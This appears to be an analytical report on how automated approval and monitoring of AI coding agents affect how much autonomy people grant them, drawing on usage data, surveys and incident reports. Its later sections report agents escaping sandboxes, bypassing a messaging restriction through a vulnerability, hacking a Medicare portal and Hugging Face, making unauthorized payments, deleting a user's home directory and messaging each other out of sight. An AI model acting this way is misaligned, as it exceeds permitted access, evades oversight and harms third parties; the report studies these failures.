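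Anthropic's stated reason is speed. People could keep up with approving every change when they wrote every line, but Claude now writes most of the code on the Claude Code team. In this case, wider use of agents came first and created the demand for automated review, which may in turn allow still wider use.

Teams still decide where Claude Ship runs and which changes need a person's approval, and the component that fixes problems cannot approve its own work. The policy is a file in the same repository as the code, where coding agents normally make edits, so a team would be wise to require a person's approval for any change to that file.

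Anthropic also reports that from June to September, the Claude Code team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it later reverted, or undid, fell by more than 40 per cent. The lower share is an improvement in reliability, but the number of bad changes may not have fallen. For example, if the team reverted 5 per cent of 1,000 merged pull requests in June and 3 per cent of 2,000 in September, the number reverted would have risen from 50 to 60.

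The real total could have risen or fallen, because Anthropic gives only minimum figures for both changes. Reverts are also a crude measure of harm, since a trivial bug counts as much as a serious one and an undiscovered bug doesn't count. The figures come from a team that used Claude's review as one layer of a broader process in the months before Claude Approvals launched, so they cannot show how safe it is to let Claude give the final approval.

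## Usage records from deployed agents

People who are offered a more autonomous mode may not use it, and those who do may not give their agents riskier work. Usage records are much better evidence of whether people use the mode than of whether they give their agents riskier work. Anthropic has published the most detailed records because it can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. Other researchers have gathered independent data from public code and registries of agent tools.

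### How long agents run

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code's turns lasted, from when Claude begins working on a message until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. But the median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable, so by this measure most use of Claude Code was no more autonomous in January than in October.

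After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people had gone back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. If so, changes in users and projects could also have lengthened the longest turns in the autumn.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied almost 18,000 coding sessions that developers had chosen to publish with their code. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. Between January and September, the median hardly changed, while the length of the longest turns fluctuated. Users interrupted the agent about as often at the end of the period as at the beginning.

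Anthropic launched auto mode and then made it the default during those months, so a large effect on behavior might have shown up. None did, but this is weak evidence because these developers were early adopters working on public projects, and many may have stopped approving commands long before. About 16 per cent of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool.

In the same data, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the committed code did rise, from under a fifth in February to over half by late summer. The number of projects in the dataset more than tripled between April and September, so new projects may account for some of the increase.

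### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Experienced users let Claude Code run without manual approval about twice as often as new users did. But Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times.

Auto-approval and interruptions can both rise because interrupting partly replaces refusing. Suppose the online shop's developer sees that the agent is about to edit the wrong file. In her first week, she clicks "no" at the prompt, and the log records a refusal. Six months later, she has turned the prompts off, so she makes the same objection by stopping the agent, and the log records an interruption.

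Anthropic takes the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users are monitoring their agents. That is plausible, but they are mostly not watching for danger. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Baumann and colleagues found that almost 15 per cent of interrupted turns ended just as the agent presented its plan, although such presentations made up only 0.1 per cent of the agents' actions. People seem most ready to interrupt over the direction of the work. Interruptions also usually come after an action has begun, which is too late to stop a deletion that takes half a second.

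The interruption rate per turn can also rise while people are checking a smaller share of what the agent does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a prompt from a novice set off about five actions and a prompt from an expert about 12. If actions per turn grew in the same way as users gained experience, the rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent of turns would be a fall from 10 to 7.5 per 1,000 actions. This is only an illustration, because "expert" in that study means someone who knows the subject of the task well, who may be new to Claude Code.

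*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, proposes as a hypothesis for later research that developers who watch the agent's output and interrupt it look less closely at its approval requests. The study also found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. We would expect the activity to matter more if people matched autonomy to risk.

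### Prompts that people had already removed

By June 2026, two months before the default changed, many Claude Code users had turned off manual approval for some or all commands. Anthropic reports that 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run nearly anything. About 62 per cent had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

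For these people, auto mode largely replaced a way of working that had little or no checking. The share of users with such a rule was also already growing by about one percentage point a week. At that pace it would have come close to 60 per cent by mid-August even if Anthropic had not changed the default. Comparing autonomy before and after the change would therefore credit auto mode with growth that was already under way.

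The most striking figures about automated approval need similar care. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review. Both are very large increases in autonomy as this report defines it.

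Longer stretches of uninterrupted work do not necessarily mean more exposure. Eight evenly spaced permission prompts would divide a 45-minute task into nine five-minute stretches. Without the prompts, the agent would work for 45 minutes at a stretch, nine times as long, but take the same actions. Exposure grows only if people respond by giving the agent more work or more dangerous work.

Anthropic's figure for pull requests is more relevant. Auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25 per cent more pull requests. If each one involves as many dangerous actions as before, exposure has risen by about a quarter, far less than ninefold. But these customers chose auto mode while it was still optional, and people keen to hand over work may already have been producing more. Anthropic does not say whether it compared their output with their own earlier output or with that of other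 customers.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm under manual approval and auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

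Among flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto mode ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would have contained serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse overall. The two modes would have equal rates of serious harm if the systems flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often, which might happen if long unattended runs look more suspicious. If the systems flag auto mode sessions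 less often than manual ones, auto mode's true advantage is larger than the published one.

Users also chose their own mode. Someone about to work on a production database may have switched to manual approval because the work was dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Anthropic does not say how it classified sessions with very broad "allow" rules. If it counted them as manual, some of the harm attributed to manual approval occurred when nobody was approving anything.

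The comparison is per session, and auto mode sessions probably contain more actions, which gives each session more chances for harm. This makes a lower share of harmful sessions more impressive. However, the share does not account for the added chances for harm from running more sessions.

### Tools that change things

Session logs give little information about permissions. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, instead studied permissions by counting the tools that developers publish for agents. Most of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that gives an agent one or more tools, such as one for reading a calendar or sending an email.

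Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 73,338 possible servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and the Smithery registry. A model helped remove those that were not real servers or did not clearly define their tools, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The data run from November 2024 to February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyze it and those that act, meaning they change something outside the agent. Fourteen people checked samples of these labels and agreed with 81 per cent of them. Stein estimated use from monthly downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers.

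Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 per cent over the 16 months, and from 21 to 71 per cent among tools from registered companies. The share of general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser or run any code, rose from 41 to 50 per cent. Their growth makes a list of permissions less informative because it is hard to predict what an agent can do with them.

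Downloads are a rough guide to use. Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a server with one reading tool and nine writing tools counts mainly as action even if the agent only reads. A team that sets up a fresh virtual machine every morning adds a download each time, while connectors that people add inside a chatbot mostly don't count. Stein suggests that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, which may differ from what they run routinely.

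To estimate the stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations and used a US government survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Most action tools support occupations in the middle of that scale, such as computer systems administration. The main exception is finance, a high-stakes field with many tools. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

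Occupation is a rough measure of stakes and can overstate or understate them. Stein notes that the medical tools process images but do not authorize prescriptions. A browser tool probably counts as ordinary computer work even when an agent uses it to move money.

Anthropic's records also suggest that people are giving agents somewhat higher-stakes work. In its study of 400,000 sessions, the share spent operating software, which includes deploying it and configuring live systems, rose from 14 to 21 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent. The average task at the end of the period would also have cost 27 per cent more on a freelance marketplace than at the start, though more expensive tasks are not necessarily more dangerous.

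In Anthropic's February sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Agents with at least one apparent safeguard took 80 per cent of all actions in the sample. Humans had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on the most complex.

Some of the danger is in the code itself, which neither company's automated approval system checks when the agent edits project files. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on each change and found that code written almost entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for code that a person and the agent wrote together. Handing over more of the writing may therefore raise both the amount of unchecked code and the number of flaws per line. These rates don't show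 that such code is three times as likely to cause serious damage, because a third of all the vulnerabilities found were of a single type.

### What caused the growth?

Most of this growth came before the oversight that might have explained it. The longest turns lengthened between October and January, and Stein's data end in February, before either company launched automated approval. Claude Code's sandbox existed by then, but users had to turn it on. Agents were evidently gaining autonomy and permissions for other reasons, so any estimate of the expansion effect has to subtract that trend.

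Better models are an obvious possible explanation for the longer turns. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The smooth growth of the longest turns suggests that capability was not the only cause. Anthropic also argues that users were giving Claude less autonomy than it could handle. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. An agent may need much less time for the same work, so this estimate is hard to compare with a 45-minute turn. But if Anthropic is right, users were holding back, as Trammell's model requires before better oversight can lead to expansion.

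Growing trust could explain why experienced users manually approve fewer actions. However, everyone in that analysis had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that often may have wanted autonomy from the start. If lighter users drop out of the data at higher session counts, auto-approval will rise with experience even if nobody changes their habits. Following the same people over time would show which explanation is right.

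Defaults also matter because Claude Code started everyone on manual approval until August, so a user who changed the setting could hardly move toward less autonomy. Some of the rise with experience may just reflect the time it takes to find the setting. Where people picked their own mode, as in the comparisons of pull requests and harm, the mode may be a result of how they work and not a cause.

### The August rollout as a natural experiment

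Researchers could use Anthropic's staggered rollout to separate some of these causes. Individual and Team plans got the new default about six weeks before Enterprise and cloud customers did. During that time, otherwise similar companies started their sessions in different modes because they had bought different plans.

Suppose agents on the average Team account took 100 actions a day before the change and 140 afterwards, while those on the average Enterprise account went from 100 to 115. The Enterprise accounts indicate what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the default is

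(140 − 100) − (115 − 100) = 25 actions a day.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It cancels out the effect of a new model that reaches both groups at once and helps them equally, as well as trust that grows at the same pace in both. Including everybody in the Team average, even those who switched back to manual approval, largely removes self-selection. If the default moved only half of the Team accounts into auto mode, the effect on each account that moved would be about 50 actions. The count must include actions that a person approved, because otherwise it would rise as soon as the prompts disappeared.

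Researchers have made similar comparisons for coding agents. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) compared GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with matched projects that did not. The trade publication LeadDev describes a University of Chicago study in which companies that used Cursor's agent as their default merged 39 per cent more pull requests than companies that did not. Both studies are about output and code quality, and neither measured the agents' permissions.

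The Enterprise group is an imperfect comparison. Anthropic had already let Enterprise customers opt in to auto mode, so some of them were using it before August, which would make the default's effect look smaller than it was. A week before the switch, Anthropic also stopped charging individual and Team customers for the classifier, which alone might have increased use. Usage also changes differently in August for hobbyists than for large companies, so comparing Team with Enterprise would be safer than including individuals. The analyst should check that the Team and Enterprise groups had been growing at the same rate before the change.

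Other parts of the rollout can serve as checks. People who had fixed their own default saw no change, so if their agents also became more active in August, something other than the default was responsible. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) records that the default stayed off in headless runs, where a script starts Claude Code with nobody at the keyboard. Researchers could therefore compare a developer's scripts with her interactive sessions, provided she did not move work between them. Researchers can repeat the test with the late September switch, when the default changed for Enterprise customers. After that, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, organizations with its configuration for US health-privacy law still started in manual approval, but they are an unusual group.

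A more basic problem is that the new default both added a check that catches more of the dangerous commands and removed the prompts. If Team customers then gave their agents more work, they may have done so because they felt safer, or only because they no longer had to answer prompts. Only the first reason is a response to better protection and would recur when the classifier next improves.

Users who switch from bypass mode to auto mode could help separate the effect of oversight from that of convenience. They already saw almost no prompts, so auto mode adds a check and, if anything, interrupts them more. If they begin to connect their agents to live databases after switching, convenience is unlikely to be the reason. Users who switch are self-selected, but Anthropic asks some users whose default is another mode whether they want to change it. If it had asked a random half of bypass users,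 comparing the two halves would have avoided this problem.

### Measuring exposure

Any of these comparisons needs data on exposure, and the published figures cover each part of it only loosely.

| Part of exposure | Closest published figures | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | Turn length, pull requests | All actions per account each week, in every mode |
| How often they are dangerous | Harm in flagged sessions | A random sample of sessions from each plan, including attempts that the classifier blocked |
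| Harm each could do | Risk scores for single actions, occupations matched to tools | Which live systems the agent could change, and whether the changes could be undone |

The grader should count blocked attempts as well as the damage that got through. Otherwise, a better classifier will make exposure appear to fall even when agents attempt harm more often. The session's mode should also be hidden from the grader.

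Outsiders can supply few usage records from deployed agents. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests using the permission settings in public projects to compare closely supervised agents with more autonomous ones. But *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found explicit permissions in only 31 of 6,145 public configuration files for agents. Companies often lack usage records too, since only 20 per cent of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited what their agents did.

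Anthropic could count actions and grade a sample of sessions for customers who allow it, but it would find it harder to determine how much harm each action could do. In its February study, Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered were real. Likewise, a command that deletes a table may look the same on the shop's test copy as on its live database, so the shop would have to tell Anthropic which database was live.

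Six weeks may also be too short, because a large company may take longer than that to approve access to production. By then the Enterprise customers would have switched too, so the comparison would probably miss the expansion of access with the highest stakes.

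## What companies that adopt agents report

Usage records show how much people let agents do, but rarely why. Anthropic published accounts of three customers in August 2026, and researchers and survey firms have asked larger groups what they allow agents to do and what stops them from allowing more.

### Three customers of Anthropic

Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, hated approving prompts, but that bypass mode was too dangerous for the company to allow, for security and legal reasons. Before auto mode came out, Kai Zhou, a staff engineer, had begun building a substitute that sent each proposed action to a small model. The model approved the routine 90 per cent and passed anything sensitive to a person on Slack. Zhou shelved the project once auto mode was available.

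Zhou now uses auto mode for all his coding, usually in three or four sessions at once. His team also runs research agents overnight. They study errors that the company's evaluation software flags, propose a change, run experiments and try again. One agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. "Only auto mode enables this kind of workload," he said. His claim is about what Nuro allows, since bypass mode could also have run all night.

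This is a case of expansion, and the abandoned prototype makes it more convincing. Nuro was holding back for safety reasons, and Zhou was working on a monitor before Anthropic offered one. But the prototype also suggests that Nuro might have reached much the same point without Anthropic's classifier.

Gusto is harder to classify. Anthropic said when it announced the new default that permission fatigue was pushing Gusto's engineers toward bypass mode, which would make the change a case of displacement. Vorwerck reports that Martin Emde, who works on Gusto's AI tools for developers, had seen the fatigue slow his team down. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer, calls auto mode a better choice than bypass mode and far faster than answering permission prompts. But Vorwerck does not say that either man had been using bypass mode.

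Some of the change at Gusto is clearly expansion. Work across several code repositories used to stall when the agent requested folder access and now runs without interruption, and unattended jobs compile daily notes from GitHub, Slack and Jira. About 10 per cent of the team's sessions since mid-May included a blocked action. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but does not report how many of the blocks were correct.

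Kunsman switches out of auto mode when a session can change production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. For him, better oversight has justified more autonomy in ordinary work but not in the highest-stakes work.

Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees in February, a month before the auto mode preview, so that figure doesn't measure how many people use auto mode. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering, says he and most of his colleagues now use auto mode in every session. They used to maintain lists of approved commands by hand. Now an agent can take a task from research to implementation, pausing only when it needs information it cannot find. Magnussen says this standard process is "really only possible because of auto mode".

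He also credits Garner's telemetry, the records it collects of what its agents do. He would consider it very dangerous to let everyone build their own workflows without those records. Telemetry helps the company notice a bad action, though it does not block one, so Garner's own oversight is also part of the reason for its wider use of agents.

| Company | What agents gained | What people kept | Effect |
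|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro | Overnight research | Zhou checks pull request reviews before they go to other teams | Expansion |
| Gusto | Unattended jobs, work across repositories | Kunsman checks production changes | Expansion, perhaps with displacement |
| Garner Health | Long tasks with few pauses | Magnussen approves messages to other people | Expansion |

At all three companies, people kept control of actions that could affect colleagues, customers or live systems. If that is typical, agents' autonomy is growing faster than the stakes of their work. But Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so a company that tried it and regretted it would be unlikely to appear. The three accounts show that some companies give agents more autonomy, but not how often this happens.

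### Autonomy without the safeguards

Other companies have given agents autonomy without waiting for good oversight. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents at 12 organizations, then surveyed another 80. Some interviewees described teams that knew the risks but were reluctant to add safeguards because they might hurt performance. One said, "For efficiency, we run with our eyes closed."

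The interviewees also described failures. One agent spent nearly an hour trying to get around a restriction on broadcasting messages, and succeeded by exploiting a vulnerability. Another launched several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted the user's home directory.

This counts against the claim that autonomy depends on oversight. A team that runs its agents without watching them has few restrictions that better monitoring could lift. But Lyu and colleagues do not say how many teams behaved this way, and 15 of their 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies. People who build agents for a living may also accept more risk than a bank or a hospital would.

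Review of finished code also sometimes weakened because there was too much to read. One interviewee said that a week's changes used to come to a few hundred lines and could now reach 20,000, so people had started to give up reading them. In such cases agents gain autonomy because oversight cannot keep up, which is the opposite of the expansion effect.

Larger surveys also find that oversight lags behind autonomy. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49 per cent can audit every agent action. If the two figures cover the same organizations, at least 21 per cent let agents act without sign-off but cannot audit everything they do. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said their AI could act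 on its own.

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, of whom 21 per cent had a mature model for governing agents, according to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*. Such a model would include clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and audit trails. Deloitte also found that 74 per cent expected to use agents at least moderately by 2027, though some of them may improve their oversight before then. An agent that acts without sign-off may be doing something as harmless as sorting support tickets, so these surveys are better evidence of how much autonomy agents have than of the stakes involved.

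### When practitioners grant more

Salerno and colleagues came closer to asking about the expansion effect. Their survey asked 107 software practitioners to choose from a list the factors that would make them more likely to grant an agent's request than other requests. Of the respondents, 55.1 per cent chose safeguards that constrain risky actions, and 57 per cent chose trust in the tool or vendor. More chose a controlled or isolated environment (82.2 per cent) and clearly bounded access (81.3 per cent).

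More than half of respondents say that safeguards would lead them to give agents more autonomy, and even more say this about limits on what an agent can access. This makes sense, because an isolated environment still contains the damage when a monitor misses something. The answers don't show how much more autonomy they would grant.

About 62 per cent of respondents also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 per cent said they would never grant it administrator rights over the computer. If they hold to this, better oversight cannot expand permissions much in those areas. But a survey answer doesn't bind them, and some may reconsider when a useful task depends on the access.

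People can also respond to better protection by paying less attention. Three of the 18 practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed did so when the agent worked in a controlled environment. One survey respondent wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools so they wouldn't have to watch them all the time. A log of permissions would record the tighter limits in this case but not the loss of human oversight.

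Checking the agent's work is often the difficulty for companies that build complex or regulated products. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies for *Agentic AI in Industry*. Seven companies used only AI assistants in production, four gave agents limited tasks such as code review, and one ran several agents together. Four of the 12 had experimented with more advanced uses than they had put into production.

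One of these four, a company subject to safety regulation, had built a group of agents to assess the risks of malfunctions, but a person still made the final evaluation. Safety-related use required documented limits on the system's behavior, which the company could not provide. Across the companies, people trusted human review most, but it became a bottleneck as agents produced more work. A reliable automated check could ease that bottleneck. It would not solve the companies' other problems, such as agents that lacked internal knowledge or performed poorly on proprietary code.

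A 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues found similar caution. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68 per cent of agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and practitioners deliberately limited autonomy to keep their systems stable. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the ten-step figure is probably out of date.

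### What companies say holds them back

Better oversight can do more to expand what agents do if security worries are what hold companies back. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes a survey of about 500 organizations, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of respondents named security and risk concerns as an obstacle to fully scaling agents, while 38 per cent named technical limitations and 38 per cent named regulatory uncertainty.

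Stanford HAI calls security the "primary obstacle" for the 62 per cent, but the percentages for all the answers add up to about 300, so respondents evidently could choose several. The respondents were also responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment, and many of them work on risk professionally.

In a survey sponsored by the software company OpenText, the Ponemon Institute asked 1,878 IT and security practitioners why their organizations would not adopt agents. The most common reason was a lack of proper risk and security controls, at 43 per cent, according to Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts*. In another survey, covered by Fortune (2025), 31 per cent cited cybersecurity and privacy concerns.

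Government surveys reach a much broader range of businesses, but they ask about AI in general. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) reports that in the third quarter of 2025, only 8.1 per cent of businesses gave privacy or security as a reason for not planning to use AI.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Security or risk |
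|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | About 500 organizations | Main obstacles to fully scaled agentic AI | 62% |
| Ponemon | 1,878 IT and security practitioners | Why their organization would not adopt agentic AI | 43% |
| Statistics Canada | Businesses in Canada | Why they do not plan to use AI in the next 12 months | 8.1% |

The shares differ so much partly because companies were asked different questions. A company that already runs agents and wants to run more has to think about what they might break, whereas many other businesses see no use for AI. The Independent Tribune reports that about 63 per cent of North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI said it was not applicable to their operations. Better oversight would not change their minds, so any expansion it brings should be concentrated among companies that already want to use agents more.

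The US Census Bureau could add a question to its AI supplement about what companies let agents do without approval. The recent supplement drew about 117,000 responses, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses them to report which business functions and tasks involve AI.

Some companies say they have acted on their worries. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 750 enterprise leaders. Nearly nine in ten organizations reported delaying AI deployments, by almost six months on average, mainly because of data security and governance concerns. A delay is better evidence of restraint than a worry is, but AvePoint, the software company that commissioned the survey, sells products that address these concerns.

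Companies' plans can also become more cautious while they invest in oversight. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, covers two VentureBeat surveys of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75 per cent allowed some production changes based on automated evaluations without human review, or were preparing to within a year. In August the figure was 56 per cent, though companies were still investing in evaluation tools.

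Spending on oversight evidently does not guarantee more autonomy for agents. Companies may have found their evaluations less reliable than they had hoped. If so, good oversight could still be a condition for letting agents change production systems. But a 19-point drop in one month may partly reflect who answered, and the figures combine what companies already do with what they plan to do.

### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

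Even when a company reports a real obstacle, removing it may not be enough to give the agent more access. Suppose the online shop keeps its agent away from the order database because of security worries, and also because nobody has connected the agent to the old ordering system. The shop would report both obstacles in a survey. A better monitor would resolve the security worries, but the agent still would not have access because the connection would be missing.

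People are also poor judges of their own behavior. Nearly 48 per cent of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they read permission requests carefully, but Anthropic's testers caught under 14 per cent of the dangerous commands. These were different people in different settings, but the contrast is a reason to doubt the self-reports. The analysts in Anthropic's trial also rarely mentioned the agent that had influenced them.

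Safety and convenience are easy to confuse as motives. Zhou told Anthropic that he didn't want to sit and click "approve" all the time. An engineer in his position could believe that the classifier's safety had persuaded him, even if he would have accepted a much worse classifier to avoid the prompts. Safety is also a more respectable reason to give an employer than convenience.

In the Ponemon survey, 65 per cent of executives said their organization had tools or processes for responding to misuse such as prompt injection, compared with 35 per cent of staff. Executives may be describing a policy that staff have never seen in use. Osterman Research found that more than four in five organizations were confident they could prevent unauthorized AI-related access to data, but up to 72 per cent of the confident ones had suffered such an incident in the past year. An overconfident company might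 give its agents more permissions because of a monitor that does very little.

Companies' reasons for adopting AI, even when sincere, may not predict the results. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* describes a study by Highfill and Samuels that compared early adopters' reasons for using AI with economic results years later. The hoped-for results sometimes appeared, but the researchers often found no clear link, and their data were too coarse to rule one out.

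Records made at the time of each decision would be more convincing. The shop's security team could record that it refused the agent access to the order database because the monitor missed one dangerous action in five. If the team granted access after the miss rate fell, and nothing else about the agent or the task had changed, the record would be good evidence that poor oversight had been the obstacle.

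## Whether permissions shrink after failures

If the online shop gives its agent the password to the order database because its monitor seems good, it should take the password back when the monitor turns out to be bad. Trammell's model also implies that a company should deploy less when it finds its safety work less effective than it believed. Several companies learned this about their safety work in 2026.

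The published incidents below can show how companies narrow an agent's permissions after a failure, but not how often, because they are a selected sample. Most come from OpenAI, which set up a public page for its agents' misbehavior after a break-in in July. A company that publishes nothing may have had just as many. Even OpenAI's record had gaps. Outside researchers revealed that its agents had filled a dormant wiki with posts. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI had considered this another example of misalignment it had already documented, and that it said the industry has no standard for reporting such cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents, but it includes only those in which an agent deliberately acted against the user's intentions, not plain mistakes. Companies also have little reason to announce that they tightened an agent's permissions after a near miss.

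### OpenAI's internal agents

The clearest example of permissions narrowing involves an unreleased OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model misbehaved when a limited group of staff used it. In one test, it was allowed to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub. The harm was small but hard to undo, because although OpenAI quickly closed the post, other people had already copied the method. Six later record-setting entries in the same contest cite it.

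OpenAI noticed the problems because it was monitoring the rollout, and it paused all internal use of the model. It then wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and has since adjusted the safeguards to interrupt people less often.

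Restoring access counts as an expansion because the model would presumably have stayed offline under the old oversight. However, staff had access similar to what they had before the pause, with better monitoring.

OpenAI took much longer to notice what another internal agent did in Australia. The agent was researching medical spending on the live internet, without the usual safeguards of public models. On 19 June it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed the government agency responsible on 10 September, at least 29 days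 after that. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or passwords.

The government added delays of its own. Staff first saw the email a day and a half after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach after nine days. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. An EU code gives AI providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The Medicare breach may not have been serious enough to qualify, and reports under the code go to European authorities.

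The delay in noticing was typical. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, mostly from May and June, which it had generally discovered or disclosed months later. The four newest all happened in June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. One agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use.

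After these and other incidents, OpenAI blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation work. The block removed a permission that the Medicare agent had used, and the extra monitoring addressed the fact that nobody had noticed the problem for months.

### A repair that failed within days

In the most serious incident, OpenAI restored access too early. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents in the company's cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to have no internet access, but could use an internal service to install software. They misused this service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. One team saw signs of this in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the service in early July did not know what the signs meant.

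On 5 July OpenAI opened a security investigation. It blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, then resumed the evaluations. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Within days they had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, obtained some private data and gained control of one server. OpenAI received an alert on 19 July, began stopping the evaluations that day, and disclosed its role two days later.

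OpenAI's second response was much larger. It quarantined the model mainly responsible, isolated research systems from one another and tightened their internet access. The blog thezvi quotes a report that OpenAI paused training of its upcoming Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. By late August some research was "slowly resuming", and OpenAI was requiring that its more capable models' written reasoning be monitored whenever they used tools in training or evaluation.

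The company called the incident a "warning shot", and its response somewhat supports Kulveit's view that visible accidents make institutions act. But the July outage was also visible, and it led only to a repair.

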